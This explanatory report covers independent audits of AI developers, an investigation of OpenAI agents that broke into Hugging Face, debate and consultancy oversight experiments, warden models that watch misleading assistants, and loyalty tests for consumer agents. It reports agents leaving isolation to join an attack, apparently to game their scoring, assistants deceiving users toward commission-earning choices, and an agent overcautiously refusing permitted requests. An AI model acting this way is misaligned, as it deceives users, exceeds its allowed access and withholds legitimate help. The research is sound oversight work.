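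Brundage and colleagues would prefer companies not to pay their auditors directly. A central fund could pay instead, as in Gujarat, with money from a regulator or an industry levy. Insurers are another possibility, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, they care mainly about harms they would have to pay for, which leaves out many that users suffer. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular arrangement because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

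They also want a body to audit the auditors. Their example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron had paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The AI version would be a nonprofit that sets standards, accredits auditors and has a second team repeat some audits with the same access as the first. It could fine careless auditors or take away their accreditation, and a government would have final approval of its standards. To prevent capture by the AI and auditing industries, people from outside both would hold a significant share of its board seats.

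A body that inspects auditors would help, but this approach has had limited success in accounting. Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board have repeatedly criticised auditors for ticking boxes, so the problem has persisted despite the reform meant to fix it.

Auditors need some protection too. A small evaluator might avoid the riskiest models if companies could sue it when their share prices fell after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, provided that people who are harmed can still hold someone responsible.

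### The industry's narrower version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, also supports outside assessment "where appropriate". It says outside assessors can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods, or supplement the developer's staff when the developer lacks expertise or time.

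The first two uses overlap with what Brundage and colleagues propose. The Forum reports that repeating a test often reveals mistakes in the original, or shows that small changes in wording alter the result. But under the Forum's approach, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. Its report does not cover broader auditing or compliance with regulations. An assessor could therefore confirm that a test of one model was sound without learning that the company had skipped the same test on another.

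The third use is valuable but is hardly oversight. Someone who designs biological tests for a company that has no biologist is working as a contractor, and should not later vouch for those tests as an independent auditor.

The Forum has practical reasons for caution. Repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, some tests reveal trade secrets, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. Few outside organisations can do the work, and they have no shared technical standards. These are reasons to limit how much auditors do, but not to let the developer set the limits.

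### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in security advisers and asked METR and Redwood to assess the agents' behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR reported its assessment in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

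Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI chose the period to be studied, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for the question about the test.

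| What the investigators could examine | What they had to leave out |
|---|---|
| Which models took part and what instructions they had | How the behaviour arose in training |
| What the agents did, in what order, and why | Whether it belonged to a wider pattern |
| Whether the agents collaborated or hid their actions | How well OpenAI's safeguards worked |
| Whether the design of the test contributed | How well OpenAI investigated, and its planned fixes |

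Within these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test would score them. To check whether their records were complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

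The data the investigators first received would not have supported that conclusion. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set of records, and they substantially revised and expanded their report. OpenAI cooperated well, but the report might have been much less complete if the company had held them to the original two days.

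They could not run the model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyze it. METR warns that this analysis probably contains errors that nobody caught.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of its scope and terms, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the report's conclusions, except where noted. This gives readers a rough idea of how much the redactions matter, but they have to trust METR's account.

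OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the outsiders' 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account in advance or checked its claims. Because OpenAI says the outside work informed its own analysis, a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that METR had confirmed OpenAI's findings.

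In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader praised the researchers but argued that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR itself thinks a full investigation would need more, including the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

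Unlike Australia's Ombudsman in the Robodebt investigation, METR had no legal power to demand documents, so it learned only what OpenAI was willing to share.

### When candour costs access

Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please the plants that paid them. METR took no fee, but its staff knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR acknowledges that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

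A simple model shows why even an investigator who cares only about informing the public might soften a report. Suppose ten equally serious incidents occur over several years, and companies decide whom to invite by looking at earlier reports. What the public learns is

incidents × share that investigators can examine × share of important findings they publish.

The figures below are invented.

| Arrangement | Incidents examined | Findings published | Equivalent in full reports |
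|---|---|---|---|
| By invitation, softened reports | 8 of 10 | 60% | 4.8 |
| By invitation, blunt reports | 3 of 10 | 100% | 3 |
| By law, with willing staff | 10 of 10 | 100% | 10 |
| By law, with staff who volunteer nothing | 10 of 10 | 70% | 7 |

With these numbers, the public learns more from softened reports. It would learn more from blunt reports only if the investigators who wrote them still received at least five invitations. However, the calculation overstates the value of softened reports because it leaves out their effect on trust. Readers who suspect that investigators hold back will doubt a favourable report even when it is complete.

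Compulsory access removes auditors' reason to soften their findings, but it may also make staff less helpful, as in the last row. METR found it valuable to talk to researchers who answered freely and prepared data on request. A legal duty to provide access would still be better here unless uncooperative staff kept more than half of the important findings from coming out.

### Government auditors or private ones

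If the law required audits, governments could carry them out or leave them to private firms. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine existing auditing regimes for guidance, most of them American. These cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

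They rated each industry on features such as how badly an accident could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries with high ratings and a few dominant companies. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies help collect the evidence and make the final judgment.

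Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take part directly in the tests that examine a model's internals or matter most for public safety. Private firms could test models without access to their internals and audit governance and security, under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

The comparison describes how these industries divide auditing work but does not measure whether the audits succeed. It assumes that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the industry. Some of the measures are crude, such as counting news search results to gauge public concern. The nine cases are a reasonable starting point for AI, but they can't show that public auditors catch more faults.

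Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations. They doubt that governments can pay enough to keep specialists or move as fast as the industry, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. By their own figures, though, Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which suggests that a government can build real expertise if it spends the money. Despite their differences, both proposals would have public bodies set standards and supervise the private auditors.

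Whitford (2026), in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, reported in August that US state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors to help assess the risks of advanced models. The European Union already requires companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to obtain independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act. Neither Meta nor the Chinese AI companies had signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

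A law that requires audits also has to define who qualifies as an auditor. Without a licence or accreditation requirement, a company could hire the least demanding auditor it can find, and no authority could bar auditors who do poor work. But if licensing is strict from the start, there may be too few auditors, and those who qualify may rush their work. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers of accreditation that become more demanding over time, with unaccredited specialists limited to narrow technical tasks. They also suggest that governments begin by requiring audits of the AI they buy for areas such as health and defence. This would increase demand for audits gradually, but it would not cover developers that sell nothing to the government.

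### Whom the auditors represent

Brundage and colleagues write that auditors should owe duties to AI users and the public as well as to the companies that hire them. But users would have little part in an audit. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while everyone else would get a summary. The company could correct factual errors in a draft and respond to the findings before they became final. Users could do neither, and they could not ask the auditor to look into something that had happened to them.

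Non-expert users could still benefit a great deal. An auditor who persuades a developer to fix a widely used model secures a systemic remedy on a scale that few other intermediaries could match, without anyone having to complain first.

Whether outside audits protect users depends on which faults the auditors look for. Outside evaluators with privileged access have concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and on deception by the models. These matter to the public, but a user is more likely to suffer from bad medical or financial advice. Brundage and colleagues' list of risks does include errors that harm users. But when they compared the list with 300 recent incidents, they set aside incidents that had not caused very significant harm, such as invented references in a textbook. Many individual complaints would probably be excluded for the same reason, even when the combined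 harm is large.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues also leaves out companies that only build products on other companies' models, though they accept that such uses need separate audits. If the vendors that screen Medicare requests built their software this way, an audit of the underlying model would not show whether the software had misread Michael Edgerly's file.

Those audits could involve users more directly. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research that found responsible AI tools often treat end users as an afterthought. They designed a process in which an outside assessor examines a system throughout its development and questions everyone involved, including users and affected communities. They tried it on a company's document-sorting software and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed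 six experts about it. The process found problems specific to each system, but the trials were too small to show whether it leads to better decisions for people who need housing.

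## Experiments in which non-experts judge AI debates

Even after a thorough audit, a user may not know whether to believe a particular answer from an AI system. In debate, the oversight method mentioned earlier, a second AI system challenges that answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, hears both sides and decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one AI system argue for one answer. The comparison tests whether a non-expert does better with two opposing advocates or with only one, which is all most people have when they ask a chatbot for advice.

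### One question, judged two ways

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to one statement, it banned them, which held back an existing market. According to the other, it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. The first statement is correct. A debate on the question had five steps:

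1. The judge picks a statement and gives a confidence level from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers assign one statement to each of two copies of the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.5.
3. Each copy writes up to 100 words without seeing what the other is writing.
4. The copies read each other's arguments and write two more rounds.
5. The judge reads everything, picks a statement again and gives a new confidence level.

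In the first round, the debater defending the correct statement pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and that US regulators had banned civil supersonic flights over the country because of sonic booms. Its opponent denied that any such aircraft worked reliably and wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has never heard of Concorde can't check either claim, but at least learns that the debaters disagree about whether the aircraft existed.

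In a consultancy, only one copy of the model argues, and the judge can question it between rounds. The researchers assign it the wrong statement to defend half the time and forbid it to concede. A judge whose consultant is defending the wrong statement may never hear about Concorde.

### Stories the judge could not read

Most of the early evidence came from questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people to argue and judge, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

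Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present that evidence. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy was about the same in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), partly because the model was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

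In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved their AI debaters by generating 16 drafts of each argument and using the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If the same is true of people, a user with a single adviser may become worse off as AI systems get better at persuasion.

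These results depended on quotations the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI models as the only judges. Debate beat consultancy overall. But on tasks where the researchers hid nothing from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On tasks based on an article, judges did best when they could read it themselves. A user who can understand the source material may therefore gain more from seeing it than from hearing two advocates argue about it.

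### An adviser who is usually right

Consultancy is an easy method to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to argue for, and it chose the right one 71 to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. A judge who heard only this consultant tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent helped the judge reject wrong answers but also led the judge to reject more right ones.

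Whether the opponent is worth having depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose a user who must choose between two answers accepts 95% of a single adviser's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, and that adding an opponent lowers these figures to 85% and 50%. With only two answers, a user who rejects the wrong one chooses the right one.

| How often the adviser is right | User's accuracy with the adviser alone | User's accuracy with an opponent added |
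|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 78% | 78% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 81.5% |

With these invented figures, adding an opponent makes the user less accurate if the adviser is right more than 80% of the time. An opponent may still be worth having if the adviser's rare mistakes are serious, such as advice that causes a tenant to lose their home.

A single adviser can help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with one unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

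### Unfamiliar topics and mistaken beliefs

Judges of the science fiction stories had no opinion about the answer beforehand. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate also works on people who start with a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 questions on ten topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of human organs. They recruited participants online, asked them not to look anything up and analysed 507 judgements. Each person judged a single session.

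The table shows the three conditions in which people judged alone. The remaining participants also discussed the question with others.

| Condition | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

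Debate raised accuracy by 16 percentage points (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate, which is worrying for anyone who relies on one fluent adviser.

The statistical test compares the debate judges with their own earlier answers, not with the consultancy group. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance with so few people. The debate group had also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. The way people changed their minds is better evidence. In the debate group, 19 judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one.

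The judges knew little about the topics and started out less accurate than a coin toss, but their starting accuracy is a poor measure of how much the public knows. The researchers had written false statements that sounded plausible and fitted a common misconception, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They also wanted about half the judges in each condition to hold the misconception, and where necessary they dropped responses at random to get that balance.

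Of the 45 debate judges who held a misconception, nine picked the right statement before the debate and 20 did afterwards. Among the 47 without a misconception, the number rose from 29 to 33. Debate seems to have helped the judges with misconceptions more, but over half of them still got the answer wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used more familiar claims, about COVID-19. Its human judges started out more accurate and gained less.

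People who were more confident in their judgements were right more often. Among those who had read a debate, including some from the discussion groups, 61% were right overall, while 74% of those who were at least 75% confident were right. An advice service could act on the confident judgements and send the rest to a specialist, but about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

In the third condition, judges read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. After the debate about US policy, for example, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the benefit of reading a debate carried over to related questions, people would need an intermediary less often. Judges answered 58.4% of these questions correctly (plausible range 49% to 67%), which was not significantly better than chance.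 Accuracy was almost the same as in the ordinary debates, and Carro and colleagues suggest on that basis that the benefit did carry over. But the margin of error on that comparison was about 14 points either way, so the results are consistent with either a full carry-over or none.

The researchers did not have specialists verify the statements, so some of the official answers may be open to dispute.

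### Panels of judges

Several judges can do better than one if their mistakes differ. If each of three judges is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each member of a three-person panel is independently right with probability p, the majority is right 65% of the time at p = 0.6 but only 35% of the time at p = 0.4. A panel is therefore less accurate than a single member if its members are wrong more often than right, as many of Carro and colleagues' judges were before the debate.

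The researchers tested voting on existing data by putting people who had judged the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes were given more weight, these figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% is the highest accuracy in the human experiments, but it beats simple majority voting by only two groups out of 72. Because the groups reused judges from the main debate condition, their improvement does not independently confirm the main result.

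Discussing the question with other people did not make judges more accurate. After reading the debate, groups of two to four people discussed the question for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In other sessions, one person discussed the question with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be due to chance. An intermediary that uses a panel may do better to collect members' votes separately than to have them discuss the question.

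Discussion could lower accuracy when all the judges were copies of one AI model. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority often gave in even when they were right. Seven judges did no better than three. In panels of seven that mixed models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. However, the researchers had also given those judges different personal backgrounds to act out, so the mix of models may not explain the gain.

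### AI models as judges

AI judges would be cheaper than people, but debate did not reliably make them more accurate. Among judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models had probably learned most of the answers in training, so the debates could add little. The small models' answers depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27% when it came second.

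To imitate the human experiment, Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold a true or false belief about each topic. The results were again mixed and are hard to interpret. Each judge was told to answer from its assigned perspective but could change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect which instruction a model followed.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without assigned sides. An AI model solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defends its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then decides whether to agree. A weaker model, which can see both the problem and the solution, judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic, but the first model still defends an answer it chose itself. This makes the comparison fairer than one in which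 consultants must mislead the judge half the time. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with computer-checkable answers.

If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The judge that approves everything would get a macro-F1 of 41 out of 100.

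| Model that solves and criticises | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

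In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67 to 82% without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one.

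The gains came mainly from catching errors. In the successful pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while their rate of rejecting correct ones stayed roughly the same. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A checking service could therefore ask for one independent critique instead of staging a full debate. The study covered only five pairs, though, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. In every pair, either both conditions were met or neither was, so the study can't show which matters more.

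### What the second system has to add

The experiments suggest that debate helps when it gives judges something they lack and can use. People judging the hidden stories couldn't read the text, but debaters could show them genuine passages. Elasky and colleagues' judges had all the information but missed errors that a better critic could point out, for example by giving an input that makes a program fail. The larger AI models in Carro and colleagues' study already knew most of the facts, and debate seldom improved their answers.

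The people in that study lacked the facts too, but they finished at 58%, below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that nobody verified the evidence, so a judge could not tell whether a claim about Concorde was true. But Khan and colleagues had also trained their judges and kept the best 21 of 30, and those judges had no misconceptions about the stories.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged no better after debate than after consultancy, although Kenton and colleagues had found an advantage for debate across their tasks. It may have been too close in ability to the debaters for their arguments to help much, but Carro and colleagues consider this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly. The condition that Elasky and colleagues identified does not resolve the conflict between these results either, because they tested critics who were free to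 agree.

### A judge with nothing at stake

None of the judges in these experiments were personally affected by the outcome. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of their decisions, and Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people would have only weak opinions. A patient in pain wants the debater who supports the treatment to be right. That might make the patient check the arguments more carefully, or accept weak ones, and the experiments can't show which.

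The judge was also the only person whose understanding mattered in these experiments. If two AI systems debated Michael Edgerly's injection, the judge would probably be whoever decided his appeal, but Edgerly would suffer the consequences of a mistake. A simple accuracy score gives equal weight to a wrongly upheld refusal and a wrongly approved treatment, though the first leaves him in pain and the second costs Medicare money. The debaters also had no client. They only had to win, whereas an advocate for Edgerly might advise him to accept a partial approval or keep some of his medical history private.

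Most of the debates were also evenly matched, often between two copies of the same model with the same word limit. Michael and colleagues point out that this removes a familiar problem of litigation, where one side may have more skill or money. It would return if each side brought its own AI system. Khan and colleagues did let different models debate each other, and rated them with a formula from chess:

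share of debates won = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is a debater's rating minus its opponent's. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer. Suppose that being right is worth 100 points. Between equally skilled debaters, the one with the correct answer wins 64% of the time. If its opponent is 200 points more skilled, it wins only 36%. An insurer could buy some of that advantage by generating more drafts of each argument and using the best, as Khan and colleagues did. It would also hold records that the patient's side might never see.

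Finally, the researchers could measure accuracy only because they already knew the answers, and one of the two options was always supposed to be right. In a real dispute, both sides may be wrong, there may be no agreed answer, or the right answer may depend on the person asking. Whether Edgerly should have the injection depends partly on how he weighs pain relief against the risks, so the debaters would have to learn about his situation and values. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could then manipulate how a person frames the question and lead them to an answer against their own interests.

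## AI assistants that advise or act for the user

Many people with a dispute can ask a chatbot for help that they might once have sought from a lawyer or an advice centre, whereas few can hear two AI systems debate their case. Each additional person costs little to serve, so a chatbot could reach people whom legal aid offices turn away, provided that its advice is good and it acts in the interest of the person asking.

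### Who takes a legal problem to a chatbot

In December 2025 and January 2026, the British legal charity JUSTICE and a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those, about one in six, had asked a chatbot for help with it. They asked about faulty goods, tenancy deposits, dismissals, debts and court procedures, problems that legal aid mostly does not cover.

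Seventy-seven people shared their chatbot conversations. One had heard from a bailiff about council tax on a home they had left months earlier and wanted a script for the phone call. Another pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Some used the chatbot to check on a human intermediary, in these cases a lawyer. One of them had a solicitor who had verified a building's height on Google Maps.

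Most of these people used the chatbot alongside other sources of help, and only 6% of them, about 14 people, relied on it alone. The group as a whole used 3.7 sources on average, including friends, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (34% against 45%), but the survey can't show whether they used the chatbot instead of one.

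Chatbot users were also younger and more likely to be male and employed. Among people with a recent legal problem, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. The survey was online, so it missed people who don't use the internet. So far, chatbots seem to have done more for people who were already finding help than for those who had none.

JUSTICE has not yet studied whether the chatbots' answers were right. Its press release *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots with a warm manner are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that people who sound vulnerable get the least accurate replies. Many of the shared conversations mixed legal questions with requests for reassurance, so the chatbots may have given the least accurate answers to the people who most needed sound advice.

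There is little evidence about official services either. *Artificial intelligence and justice*, Sargeant's review for the Nuffield Foundation, mapped 45 AI tools that the UK justice system uses or is developing. Few had a published evaluation. Evaluators relied on staff's estimates of the time they saved and how satisfied they were with the output. Sargeant found no study of what happened to people after an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their cases. A tool could save an advice centre hours of work without reducing the share of its clients who lose their homes.

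Sargeant also found that AI models built for legal work are more reliable on UK legal tasks than general-purpose models, yet general-purpose models dominate. Their dominance seems to reflect commercial availability more than evidence about what helps people with unmet legal needs.

### A second model that watches the first

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested whether an AI adviser can protect people from a misleading AI assistant. They recruited 120 people online, with an average age of about 30. Each person made four decisions with an assistant's help: which of two candidates to hire, how much computer access to give a coding agent, which business plan to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two decisions, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee, and in the other two it was honest.

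Some participants also had an adviser, a second AI model called a warden. After each message from the assistant, the adviser either stayed silent or sent the participant a private note. It could not block messages or see the assistant's private reasoning, and the participant could ignore it.

Misleading assistants achieved their target decision 65.4% of the time without the adviser and 30.4% with it. But when the assistant was honest, the adviser reduced the share of good outcomes by 8.6 percentage points on average.

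| Decision | Drop in misleading assistants' success | What the adviser did when the assistant was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 45 points | Encouraged some people to avoid risk at the cost of a better expected return |
| File access | 39 points | Made people less willing to share a folder, though they often offered single files instead |
| Board pitch | 38 points | Moved people towards the better plan |
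| Hiring | 19 points (could be chance) | Mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering |

Everyone in the study had an assistant, so some of the people counted in the 65.4% might have made the same poor choice without one. The study also can't show whether a misleading assistant with an adviser is better than no assistant.

Whether an adviser is worth having depends on how many assistants are misleading. Suppose a share m of them are, and a bad decision costs the same whatever caused it. By the study's figures, the adviser does more good than harm if

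35.0 × m > 8.6 × (1 − m),

which is true when m is above about 20%. If giving in to a misleading assistant costs ten times as much as being too cautious with an honest one, the threshold falls to just over 2%. An adviser may therefore make sense for someone investing a pension even if most assistants are honest, but not for someone choosing a kettle.

The adviser in this experiment was a weaker model than the assistant. To find out how much that mattered, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the people with AI models and ran thousands of conversations in 14 situations. Misleading assistants succeeded 34.7% of the time with no adviser and 13.5% of the time with an adviser no more capable than the model playing the user. Using an adviser as capable as the assistant lowered the success rate only slightly more, to 10.8%.

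These simulations are a poor guide to people's behaviour, because the simulated clients followed the adviser's warnings much more closely than the human participants did. The adviser also did more harm when the assistant was honest, reducing good outcomes by 14.8 points. Just telling the client to be sceptical also worked fairly well, although several advisers did better. The content of the warnings seems to have mattered, since misleading assistants succeeded 23 points less often when the adviser explained its concern than when it sent a fixed warning.

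An adviser of this kind has access only to the conversation. If a travel agent's software leaves out the cheaper hotels, there may be nothing suspicious for the adviser to detect. Such an adviser would not have helped Michael Edgerly, because he never interacted with the software that screened his injection.

### Whose agent is it?

An AI adviser could mislead the user if its maker earns a commission on what the user buys. For human advisers, the law has long addressed this problem through fiduciary duties. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, has discretion over someone else's affairs and must put that person's interests first. Fiduciaries must also take reasonable care, stay within their instructions and disclose conflicts of interest. A fiduciary who takes a secret commission on a recommendation breaks the duty of loyalty.

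AI companies generally do not accept such duties towards consumers. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that all four make the user bear the risk of relying on an answer. A more expensive plan generally gives the user more capacity, but the company takes on no greater duty of loyalty. By contrast, companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents, because the firms might otherwise lose legal privilege over their clients' documents. Greenwood concludes that the consumer terms are a market choice that companies could change.

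Legal privilege may not protect what someone confides in a chatbot. In 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that privilege did not cover material a defendant had prepared with Claude on his own initiative. But a federal court in Michigan protected AI-assisted material prepared by a litigant without a lawyer, so the law is unsettled.

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, and Stanford University have a joint project on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as purchases as well as answering questions. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, the project aims to make agents act in the consumer's interest and to set up a neutral service that rates them.

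Greenwood wrote a loyalty test for the project. It gives an AI model a contract that lists its duties and a file that sets limits, such as $200 per purchase and a list of approved shops. The model responds to 47 requests, 40 from consumers and seven from businesses, and a second model compares each reply with what a loyal agent should have done. No prototype from the project was ready, so Greenwood tried the test on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

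The model passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. It always asked for confirmation before a purchase. In all seven failures it refused a request it should have carried out. For example, it would not estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic or suggest a restaurant, because it treated limits on what it could buy as limits on everything it could do. Stressing a model's duties can apparently make it too cautious to be useful.

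The test provides much less evidence about loyalty, because only three scenarios presented a conflict of interest that the scoring could assess. The model passed all three, but one pass was doubtful because the model was supposed to disclose any commercial ties when it recommended a television, and its reply did not clearly do so. Greenwood also found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the scoring, which had counted scenarios with no conflict as passes.

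Nobody in the test tried to make the model disloyal, and the contract stated the model's duties. A company that wanted to favour its partners could train or instruct its agent to do so. Greenwood acknowledges that the test does not cover incentives from training, deliberate attacks or long conversations. The test shows that testers can turn a vague duty into repeatable checks, but it can't certify that any agent on sale is loyal.

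### One agent for many consumers

Consumer Reports' *Loyal Agents* says the project builds on the organisation's experience with services such as Permission Slip, which already acts as an authorised agent for consumers. People use it to ask companies to delete their personal data or stop selling it.

A company may ignore a single request, but an organisation that sends requests for many people deals with the same companies repeatedly. It can learn which ones ignore requests and take a pattern of cases to a regulator, which gives consumers some of the advantages Galanter attributes to repeat players. An AI system could extend this approach to refunds or benefit appeals by doing the paperwork for each case.

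A chatbot that helps a million people separately gains none of these advantages unless its operator compares their cases. The operator would need their consent, because the details that reveal a pattern are often medical or financial.

### Making loyalty a legal duty

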